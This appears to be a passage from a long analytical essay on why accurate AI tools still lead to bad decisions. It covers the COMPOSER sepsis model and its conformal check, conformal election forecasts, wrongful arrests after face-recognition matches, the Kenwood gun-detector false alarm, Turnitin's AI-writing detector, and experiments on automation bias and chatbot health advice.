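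The best reply to the critics is that a check on the inputs doesn't require knowing patients' diagnoses and can reject an implausible set of measurements before anyone acts on the result. Measuring a sepsis model's error rate requires a hospital to establish which patients really had sepsis, which is slow and expensive. In Springer Nature Communities' *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, the developers of one sepsis model compare the check to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when somebody plugs an appliance into a socket with the wrong voltage.

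A detector can be worth installing even if it misses most faults, just as a circuit breaker can. But its usefulness is a weaker reason to treat a high detection score as evidence that the whole system is safe, because most errors in service may occur on familiar inputs, which the detector correctly accepts.

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

Shashikumar and colleagues developed COMPOSER, the sepsis model with the circuit breaker, at the University of California San Diego. It is the clearest deployed example of a conformal safeguard, and a later trial measured patient outcomes. No accident prompted the trial, so it is useful here as a test of what the safeguard adds.

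COMPOSER works in three steps.

1. It converts a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records into a compact representation that is meant to be robust to missing measurements.
2. It compares this representation with reference cases from septic and non-septic patients. If the new case does not conform to them at a chosen confidence level, the result is "indeterminate".
3. If the case conforms, a neural network calculates a risk score, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert.

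Conformal theory can limit how often such a check rejects a case that is exchangeable with the reference cases, but not how often the model is wrong about the cases that pass. Exchangeability is also doubtful here because the developers selected the reference cases deliberately. The strength of the prior evidence is therefore best described as a measured criterion.

In development, Shashikumar and colleagues applied the model to more than 6 million prediction windows, each one occasion for a prediction. The check labelled roughly 20% of non-septic windows and 8% of septic windows indeterminate. The rates were lower in emergency departments (14% to 16% of non-septic windows and 7% to 10% of septic windows) than in intensive care (25% to 28% of non-septic windows and 12% to 14% of septic windows).

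At the emergency department of a second hospital, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network. For 20 patients, that means a false alarm about every 80 minutes instead of every 17. The share of alerts that were correct hardly changed, at 13.4% against 13.0%. If both figures count the same alerts, correct alerts must also have become much rarer, perhaps because the model issued fewer repeat alerts for the same patient. The two networks also differed in more than the conformal check, so the check may not explain the whole reduction in false alarms.

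The sepsis prediction model COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,152 septic patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the preceding 23 months. The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, and it listed the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already under way or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

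Nurses received 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. In more than half of their answers, they chose to notify a doctor at once. They closed only 5.9% of the alerts without answering. Patients whose nurses chose to notify a doctor got antibiotics sooner, though nurses may have chosen this option for the patients who looked most ill.

To estimate what would have happened without COMPOSER, the researchers fitted a statistical model to data from the earlier months. The model accounted for season, patient numbers, COVID-19, age, other illnesses and the severity of organ failure.

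| Outcome for septic patients | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

Observed mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. More than half of that difference comes from the forecast that mortality would have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%. A rise is plausible, because the trial ran from December to April and sepsis patients fare worse in winter. The fall from the earlier rate is much less impressive, since 109 of the 1,152 patients died instead of about 119, and chance often produces a difference of that size. The improvement in treatment is more convincing because it hardly depends on the forecast.

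Mortality fell by a statistically significant amount at the safety-net hospital, which serves poorer patients, but not at the specialist academic centre. Both hospitals used the same model with the same conformal check, so the check cannot explain the difference. Differences in patients, staffing or the response to alerts might explain it, as might chance. The non-significant result doesn't prove that COMPOSER had no effect at the academic centre, especially over only five months, and treatment improved at both hospitals.

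The estimate of 22 lives saved is also hard to reconcile with the number of alerts. If 20% of alerts were correct, as in earlier testing, about 225 septic patients received a correct alert during the trial. Saving 22 of them would have prevented nearly all the deaths expected in an average group of that size. Alerts may have been correct more often during the trial, the patients who triggered them may have been unusually ill, or the estimate may be too high. Boussina and colleagues speculate that the project made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

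The trial provides some evidence that the model, the conformal check, the nurse's alert and the six months of preparation helped as a package. It gives no estimate of the check's own contribution, because no group of patients had the same model without the check. Patients were also not randomised, and both departments started on the same day, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The trial did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

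### The limits of abstention

When COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate, the patient still needs care, but Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how users should treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. In San Diego, an alert required a score above the threshold, so neither kind of patient would have triggered one, and a nurse who relied on alerts could not have told them apart.

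In development, the check rejected every septic window for a median of only 1.1% of septic patients. At that rate, about 13 of the 1,152 patients in the trial would have had no usable prediction when they needed one.

Those 13 may not be a random selection. A result can be indeterminate because too many measurements are missing, and measurements can be missing because nobody has yet thought the patient ill enough to order them. An abstention is still better than a reassuring low score based on almost no data. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest separating indeterminate cases by how much data is missing, so that the system can recommend further tests, and using the weekly rate of abstentions to decide when to update the model.

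Abstention also makes products harder to compare. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the check reject more cases, but staff must then assess more patients without the system's help. A low false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

### Election night and the order of counting

COMPOSER checks one patient at a time. Such a check can miss an unrepresentative collection of inputs, because each input may be ordinary on its own. The Washington Post's election-night model illustrates this problem. In 2021, when hospital deployments were "still to come", *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* listed the model among the real applications of conformal prediction.

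The Washington Post's election model estimates how many votes remain to be counted and how they will split. According to the description of its software, *elex-live-model*, it compares current results with a historical baseline and relates the differences to each area's demographics. It then uses conformal prediction to calculate the range of uncertainty. The newspaper's director of engineering said in Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020) that the newspaper did not intend the tool to call races.

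The counted counties would be exchangeable with the rest if counties finished counting in random order, but small communities tend to finish first, and the east coast tends to finish before the west. The prior evidence was a formal guarantee that depends on this exchangeability. The builders knew the condition did not hold, so they added an assumption based on the 2016 results.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses the 2020 results to re-create the problem. The researchers treated the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone as already counted and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in the other 1,957. They aimed for intervals that contained the true figure 90% of the time. With quantile regression, the kind of model the Post used, the intervals contained it in 78.2% of counties. About 427 counties fell outside their intervals, compared with about 196 expected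 at 90% coverage. With ordinary linear regression, coverage was 74.3%.

Giving more weight to Eastern counties demographically similar to the one being predicted raised coverage to 82–84%. The accompanying theorem bounds the loss of coverage by how much the counted and uncounted cases differ, but nobody knows that difference on election night.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) tests another repair on about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone and randomly within each zone. With a fixed method, coverage over the latest 300 counties dropped well below 90% whenever the sequence entered a new time zone. The adaptive method stayed close to 90%. It widens the next interval after each miss and narrows it by a ninth as much after each success. These adjustments balance at one miss for every nine successes, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% for any sequence of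 data. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it covers only the average over a long sequence, and the method needs each result before making the next prediction.

Both studies are re-creations, so their figures do not describe the Post's live forecasts. Stanford reported that in 2020 the live model favoured Joe Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania for several days, and that he won all three. Three correct forecasts are compatible with a wide range of coverage rates. Neither Stanford's account nor the builders' later description of their method gives the share of live intervals from 2020 to 2024 that contained the final result.

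The builders changed the method. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès call the previous model unstable and show that its prediction errors follow different patterns in different elections. Testing the model on past elections, as they had done for 2020, is therefore less reassuring. The new version combines two predictions and gives more weight to the more reliable one. The first uses fully counted counties and their demographics. The second uses nearly finished counties to estimate how late votes shift the result in each state.

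The new intervals also aim for about 90% coverage. The method estimates errors separately for groups of counties that have behaved differently in the past. It assumes that the errors are independent, but not that they all follow the same distribution. This assumption is more believable than random reporting order, but a regional swing that the model's variables don't capture could violate it.

### Changes that leave the inputs the same

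Researchers had told the Post's designers that people shown an average forecast with its uncertainty tend to ignore the uncertainty, so the designers showed a shaded range and left out the average. Showing a single bold number instead would not have changed the forecast's statistical coverage, but readers might have drawn quite different conclusions.

San Diego was just as deliberate in choosing who would receive the alert. Doctors in the emergency department may have 15 to 20 patients at once and might not open a chart in time, so the alert went to nurses, who open charts often. If the hospital redirected it to doctors, more alerts might go unread, but the conformal check would reject the same patients that day because their blood tests and vital signs would be the same. The check would also miss the departure of trained nurses or a new rule about who may order antibiotics.

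Such changes can eventually affect the data. COMPOSER's developers note in their Springer Nature Communities article that introducing a model can change how staff work and therefore what data the model receives. If nurses start requesting more tests, for instance, a monitor may detect the shift some weeks later but cannot identify the cause.

The San Diego team therefore monitored more than the inputs. A dashboard tracked the typical value of every input, and every two weeks the team checked how many septic patients the model caught and how many alerts were right. The team also logged nurses' answers to the alerts, which Boussina and colleagues report remained consistent over the five months. But a nurse's click on "will notify MD immediately" does not show whether the doctor read the message.

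## When a match or an alert is taken for a finding

A COMPOSER alert prompted a nurse to recheck a patient, and staff still had to decide whether the patient had sepsis. Police rules on face recognition usually treat a match similarly, as a lead for detectives to check. Since 2024, however, several Americans have gone to jail after a face match linked them to a crime, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Schools and universities have made similar mistakes with gun detectors and software that looks for AI-written essays.

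### Two ways to search for a face

A face recognition system turns a photograph into a string of numbers and compares it with the string for each person in a database called the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The American standards agency NIST tests such systems, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two ways of using the scores.

In identification mode, the operator sets a threshold above zero, and the system returns only people whose scores exceed it. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return somebody. The operator can keep this rate low through the choice of threshold. Border watchlists work this way, and the correct result is usually an empty list.

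In investigation mode, the threshold is zero, so the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance. Police typically use this mode for crime-scene photographs. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every face on the list is somebody else's, so the false positive rate is 100% by design. NIST therefore expects a person to review the candidates after every search.

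The accuracy figure for investigation mode is the share of searches that put the right person at the top of the list, counting only searches for people who are in the gallery. The best algorithms do extremely well on this measure. In NIST's tests of algorithms from 2018, the best one failed to put the right person first in 0.14% of searches of a gallery of 12 million people. In the *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the top candidate was right in all 3,513 searches of a gallery of about 180,000 images.

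Suppose that police run 1,000 searches in investigation mode, that 600 of the culprits are in the gallery, and that the algorithm ranks those culprits first 99.9% of the time. It finds 599 of them and misses one, putting an innocent person first instead. The other 400 searches also produce a top candidate, who must be innocent of the crime because the culprit isn't in the gallery. About 40% of the top candidates are therefore the wrong person, although the algorithm is 99.9% accurate. A perfect algorithm would reduce the number of innocent people only from 401 to 400.

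| Culprits in the gallery, out of 1,000 | Top candidates who are the culprit | Top candidates who are innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 899 | 101 |
| 600 | 599 | 401 |
| 300 | 300 | 700 |

The accuracy figure is the same in every row, and a detective looking at a single result cannot tell which row applies.

Crime-scene photographs are also worse than the ones in these tests. In the British test, the faces were in focus and the eyes were about 200 pixels apart. Even with NIST's good portraits, at least 5% of images produced scores too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, although the right person often still ranked first. A low score doesn't prove that two photographs show different people, since a poor photograph of the same person can produce one.

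### A threshold that British police raised and then lowered

Police could avoid many of the false candidates by using a threshold. In the British test, at any setting from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found everyone who was in the gallery and returned nobody for the people who weren't. At 2010, 5% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned somebody, a rate that would still cut the 400 innocent candidates in the example to about 20. At 7727, the algorithm missed 5% of the people who were in the gallery.

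The perfect result comes from only 401 volunteers. Even if the 3,513 searches were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.09%. It could be higher still, because several photographs of one volunteer are not independent. The National Physical Laboratory also notes that police may need different thresholds for images of different quality. It did not test how well officers judge the candidates they receive, which is where the American cases went wrong.

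British police have already tried a higher threshold on the older algorithm that searches the Police National Database. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that an earlier test by the same laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold in September 2024 to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

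Those two percentages do not show how many useful leads the forces lost. Some of the lost matches must have been correct, and others would have pointed to innocent people. The forces noticed the missing leads immediately, whereas a detective who wastes a day on a false lead may never report it as a fault in the system. The Home Office plans to use the Idemia algorithm in a new matching service, so the police will have to choose a threshold again, and the algorithm's perfect score applies only within the range of thresholds that produced it.

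### Florence, Kentucky

Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition and did not adequately check the result. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

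On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. For now, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law.

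This ruling is on the law, because at this early stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. No court has yet found that Kilmer relied on the match alone.

Osorio's complaint also describes the department's own policy, under which face recognition provides investigative leads and cannot establish identity by itself. Under a similar model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet, a search result is not a positive identification and doesn't establish probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest. If Osorio's account is right, the department had a clear written rule, and it did not prevent the arrest.

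*FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's second-hand summary of the lawsuit, reports that the search returned two different men, Osorio and the owner of a Facebook profile. If that is correct, at least one of the matches had to be wrong, and anyone who looked at both results would have seen this.

### Fargo, North Dakota

In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody before her release in December. Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* that Lipps has said she had never been to North Dakota and that her bank records put her in Tennessee during the crime.

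Police in a different city, West Fargo, ran the face search while investigating a similar fraud. They searched for the faces on fake identity cards that suspects had used. West Fargo's police chief later said that the software had identified a "potential suspect with similar features" to Lipps, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective compared the bank's surveillance video with her driving licence photograph and social media accounts.

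Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation, but in March 2026 he admitted that his detectives had made mistakes. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched with the surveillance pictures as well as the card. Zibolski pointed out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it.

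If the match was correct and the card did carry a picture of Lipps, the match showed that a fraudster had obtained her picture, not that she had been at the bank. In that case, a better algorithm would have returned the same name with more confidence, and the detectives would still have misunderstood the result.

West Fargo's police had the same match but charged nobody in their own case because their detectives lacked enough evidence. The evidence in the two investigations may have differed in other ways, but the comparison shows that the software's output did not force anyone to make an arrest.

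Zibolski admitted the mix-up over the photographs, so it is one of the best-established facts in any of these cases. Lipps's broader claims, including malicious prosecution, remain allegations. She sued the city and a detective in September 2026, for $10 million according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by early December the city had asked the court to dismiss the suit.

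### Jacksonville, Florida

Two investigations in the Jacksonville area involved a number that looks like a probability. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Jacksonville Beach police sent pictures of him to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon", and he repeated the statement in his warrant application.

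Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case. His lawyers explain in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that a similarity score measures how close two strings of numbers are. Nobody had calibrated the score as a probability, so 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person.

To turn the score into a probability, O'Connell would have needed to know how often searches with similar photographs and scores had found the right person, and to have some idea of how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery. According to the complaint, he didn't even have the number of other candidates or their scores. A 93% score would be much better evidence if the next candidate scored 60% than if twenty others scored 92%.

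Some of Dillon's allegations rest on documents that his lawyers quote, such as O'Connell's notes, the warrant application and the department's written policy. Other claims are weaker, because the lawyers state only "upon information and belief" that the search used phone pictures of a computer screen showing the surveillance video, and that the sergeant's email contained no warning about the limits of a match.

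The police say the match was not their only evidence. They say that two witnesses picked Dillon out of a group of similar photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The complaint describes one witness, a restaurant manager who was busy during the incident and was "100% percent sure". It also alleges that nobody showed the girl any photographs.

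The manager's certainty is weaker evidence than it seems, even if she was honest. A face search picks out the people in a huge gallery who look most like the culprit. An officer then places one candidate's photograph among five others, chosen because they resemble him. Even an innocent candidate probably looks more like the culprit than any of the other five, so a witness who remembers the culprit well may choose him for that reason.

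The 1,000 searches produced 599 culprits and 401 innocent people. Suppose police put each of them in a separate lineup of six, and witnesses recognise a culprit 80% of the time, which gives 479 correct choices. If witnesses chose the innocent candidates at the rate of a random guess, one time in six, they would pick 67 of them, and 12% of the people chosen would be innocent. But if the candidates' resemblance to the culprit led witnesses to choose them 60% of the time, they would pick 241, and the innocent share would be 33%, not much lower than the 40% before the lineup. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever the search and the witness respond to the same resemblance.

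O'Connell's warrant application described the man the manager chose as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge could easily read that as two independent pieces of evidence. The complaint also alleges that the application left out evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the culprit. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county over three days, and the manager had called the culprit a regular customer.

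Jalil Richardson was arrested in a similar way. Investigators compared his photograph with surveillance footage in a stolen-car case, and the buyer of the car picked him out of a lineup. His wife said officers told the family he was an "85% match". Timecards later showed that he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. The Sheriff's Office has said face recognition was only one part of its investigation.

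Courts have not agreed on whether a facial recognition match followed by a lineup is enough to justify an arrest. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested over a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a lineup. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the victim had picked her, and that the judge noted the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. According to Dillon's complaint, Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

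According to the same complaint, 15 wrongful arrests after incorrect face matches are publicly known in the United States, and more than half involved a lineup. As with the medical-device reports, nobody knows the number of uses, so this count can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The count also probably omits cases in which the wrong person pleaded guilty or had no timecards to show.

The prior evidence is hard to label. Biometric Update reports that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office uses a state-wide system running Idemia's algorithms, and Reason reports that West Fargo's police use a Clearview AI product. Independent laboratories have measured algorithms of this kind, including a version of Idemia's. But a good score for one version doesn't establish how well another matches a blurred picture against a gallery of 38.5 million images, the size of Florida's in 2022. For these arrests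 the safest label is "vendor's claim only", although the technology in general has a measured criterion behind it.

### Kenwood High School

A detective may have months to check a face match, but staff have only minutes when a camera system reports a gun, so any correction has to reach people just as fast. In the Baltimore County incident described at the beginning, which took place at Kenwood High School on the evening of 20 October 2025, the correction existed before anyone acted on the alert.

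| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | The system raises an alert about a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Security staff review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert |
| 7:23 | Police arrive |

Staff had cancelled the mistaken alert within about two minutes, but the principal reported it 11 minutes later. Police arrived six minutes after that and handcuffed the boy with the crisps. The inspector general who investigated the incident found that a text message had hidden the cancellation.

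Only a vendor's claim supports the strength of the prior evidence. Omnilert, which sells the detector, acknowledged a false positive and said the process had worked as intended because the system had passed a possible threat to people for verification. That fairly describes the first two minutes. But by 7:17 the alert had already been checked, and the result had not reached the person who needed it.

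The detector was also wrong, so the case doesn't show that a perfectly accurate model can cause such an incident. But guns are so rare at any given school that most alerts from even a very good detector are likely to be false. Alerts will therefore normally be cancelled, and the cancellation message is at least as important as the alert.

### Essays and the 1% figure

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker is common in universities, added a detector of AI-written text in 2023. The detector flags a document when it attributes more than 20% of the text to AI. The company states that fewer than 1% of documents written by people are wrongly flagged. Turnitin has also said that the detector misses about 15% of AI-written text in order to keep false accusations rare.

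Whether a 1% false positive rate is low depends on how many students use AI. For example, the detector might check 10,000 essays and flag 85% of those written with AI and 1% of the rest.

| Essays written with AI | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,700 | 80 | 4% |
| 5% | 425 | 95 | 18% |
| 1% | 85 | 99 | 54% |

If AI wrote one essay in five, nearly all of the flags are right, but in a class where cheating is rare, about half of the flagged students are innocent. The number of false flags hardly changes between the rows, so a university with many honest students will get false flags in either case. Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation in 2023 when it switched off Turnitin's detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in the previous year, so a 1% error rate could have meant about 750 false accusations.

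An honest student also faces the detector many times. Over 24 essays, a 1% chance of a false flag on each gives a 21% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector responds to style and may flag the same student repeatedly while never flagging most others. A panel that thinks a second flag confirms the first would then make the same mistake as an officer who thinks a lineup confirms a face match.

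Australian Catholic University used the detector until March 2025. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded almost 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and their internet search histories to defend themselves. The university took six months to clear one nursing student, whose transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs.

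Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, told the ABC that the figures were substantially overstated. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. The dismissed quarter is not the detector's error rate, because it includes referrals that had nothing to do with AI and because a panel may wrongly dismiss or uphold a case.

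If Broadley's account is right, the university's formal rule was sound and its final decisions followed it. But much of the harm to the nursing student came from the wait. An accusation that takes half a year to withdraw can lead to someone losing a job, even if nobody treats the flag as proof at a hearing. The prior evidence is again a vendor's claim, because outsiders cannot check Turnitin's figure against the essays it is based on.

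### Whether the users are to blame

Sellers and police chiefs respond to cases like these by saying that the tools did what their makers promised and people ignored the instructions. Turnitin does warn universities not to use its result as the sole basis for action against a student. Training materials for Florida's face recognition system describe it as "an investigative tool only", and Jacksonville Beach's own policy calls the results "strictly investigative leads". If Dillon's account is accurate, O'Connell had months to compare Dillon's prominent facial scar with the video, and a careful detective would have done so.

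The reply is partly right. It fits Lipps's case best, since the software's result reached Fargo with a cautious description and detectives still misunderstood it. It fits the other cases less well, given the information the decision-maker had.

| Case | What the person received | What the person lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon | One name and "93% match" | The other candidates and what the score meant (alleged) |
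| Lipps | A possible match from another department | The fact that the search had used only a fake card |
| Kenwood | An alert | The cancellation |
| A flagged essay | A percentage | The likelihood that the student had cheated |

The essay percentage is easy to misread in the same way as Dillon's 93%. If a Turnitin report shows 84%, the software attributes 84% of the text to AI. A lecturer could reasonably take it for an 84% chance that the student cheated, especially when it comes in a serious-looking report. A warning elsewhere in the report to look for other evidence does not prevent this misreading, because it does not explain how strong the percentage is as evidence. People also tend to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias, but a lecturer could misread an unexplained percentage even without that bias.

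Warnings are also easy to lose when one person passes a result to another. In an Ohio case, a detective obtained a warrant for Qeyeon Tolbert's home after a search with Clearview AI. The company states in its disclaimers that its results are only investigative leads. According to NACDL's *State v. Tolbert*, defence lawyers say the detective left this out of the affidavit and presented the match as a positive identification. Dillon makes a similar allegation about his own warrant. A judge can't take the warning into account if the affidavit omits it.

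A department can do more to prevent the next case by changing what people receive and what they must check before they act than by blaming users, although blaming users explains why a particular officer may be liable. Fargo made some of these changes the day after Zibolski's admission. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers should submit all available pictures of a suspect, and they may no longer use searches by other police agencies. They must record how many leads a search produced and what else supports the identification. A supervisor must review each case for independent evidence before it goes to a prosecutor.

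These rules address the mistake that put Lipps in jail more directly than another "lead only" warning would. But the policy does not expressly require officers to tell a judge the number of candidates or the quality of the photograph when they apply for a warrant.

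## Why accurate advice does not ensure accurate decisions

The arrests after face matches do not show whether other detectives would have done better with the same information. Experiments can help answer such questions because researchers can give hundreds of people the same advice, make some of it deliberately wrong, and check their decisions against the right answers.

People can misuse advice in two ways. One is automation bias, which includes failing to look for other evidence as well as disregarding it. The opposite error, often called under-reliance, is to ignore good advice. Suppose that the advice is right in a share a of cases, and that people decide correctly in a share r of cases after right advice and a share w after wrong advice. Then

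joint accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w.

Let r be how often people decide correctly when the model is right, and w how often they decide correctly when it is wrong. Under-reliance lowers r, and automation bias lowers w. If a model is right 90% of the time, r is 85% and w is 30%, the joint accuracy is 76.5% + 3% = 79.5%. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would gain nothing from this model. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% would increase joint accuracy only to about 82%. Raising r to 95% instead would increase it to 88.5%, as long as people didn't also start to follow more of the wrong advice.

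### Wrong advice for radiologists and nurses

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, but the researchers chose wrong ones for 12 of the next 40.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. By the formula above, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time over the 40 images, whereas copying every suggestion would have made them right 70% of the time.

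The researchers chose the 30% error rate, so the experiment shows how readers respond to a mistake but does not estimate how often a real product makes one. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong.

Later work found a similar pattern in nursing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients in a simulated remote-monitoring system and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

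Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon, notes marking the relevant data, both or neither. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. If performance is how much more participants worried about patients in danger than about stable ones, a fall of that size means they worried more about the stable patients.

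Notes showing the reasons for a prediction had very little effect. Participants followed a wrong prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the marked data did not support it. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the bar "swept everything else away".

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the 12 nurses were too few to show how professionals would respond. A nurse on a ward can also check on the patient or ask a colleague, which nobody could do in the simulation. The radiologists' results suggest that trained staff could still be misled, though less easily.

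### An imperfect model as a second check

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues against keeping imperfect models away from staff, a conclusion hospitals might draw from these experiments. It uses laboratory safety as an example. A benchmark had rated language models unsafe for laboratories because they found fewer than 70% of hazards. But if a researcher notices 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices only half of the hazards, the same AI would reduce the share missed from 50% to 15%.

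The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the researcher looking just as hard when the AI raises no warning. If people relax, they catch fewer of the hazards the AI misses. The following table keeps the AI at 70% and assumes the researcher acts on every warning.

| Share of the AI's misses that the researcher catches | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 80% (as careful as before) | 6% |
| 50% | 15% |
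| 33% | 20%, the same as without AI |
| 20% | 24% |

So the second check does harm only if the researcher's vigilance drops from 80% to below a third. The mammography results suggest that such a large drop can happen. Radpour agrees that uncritical deference is the most dangerous case but maintains that it is uncommon when the AI only advises or audits. Radpour presents no experiment to support this, and the AI in both medical experiments only advised. Still, Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, so it can help. People can preserve some of their independence by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's.

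### Members of the public with a chatbot

The radiologists and nurses in the experiments could plainly see the advice, and they followed it too often. Members of the public who consult a chatbot about their health often fail to get the right advice, or don't recognise it when they do.

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 members of the public had to identify the condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and did no better than the control group.

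The models in that study are now old, and newer systems do very well on their own. In June 2025, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians.

This result doesn't show that the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed. MAI-DxO asked questions and ordered tests in a simulated case, and the answers it got from the case file were accurate. A worried person at home may leave out the important symptom or describe it badly. Better models may ask better questions, so the gap could well be smaller today, but measuring it would require a new study with real users.

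Some accuracy is lost when people describe their symptoms. In a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, the odds that the advice in borderline cases would change were 11.7 times as high (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) when family or friends played down the symptoms, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. Most changes were towards less urgent care. The service also made mistakes unrelated to how people described their symptoms. In more than half of the clear emergencies, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to the emergency department.

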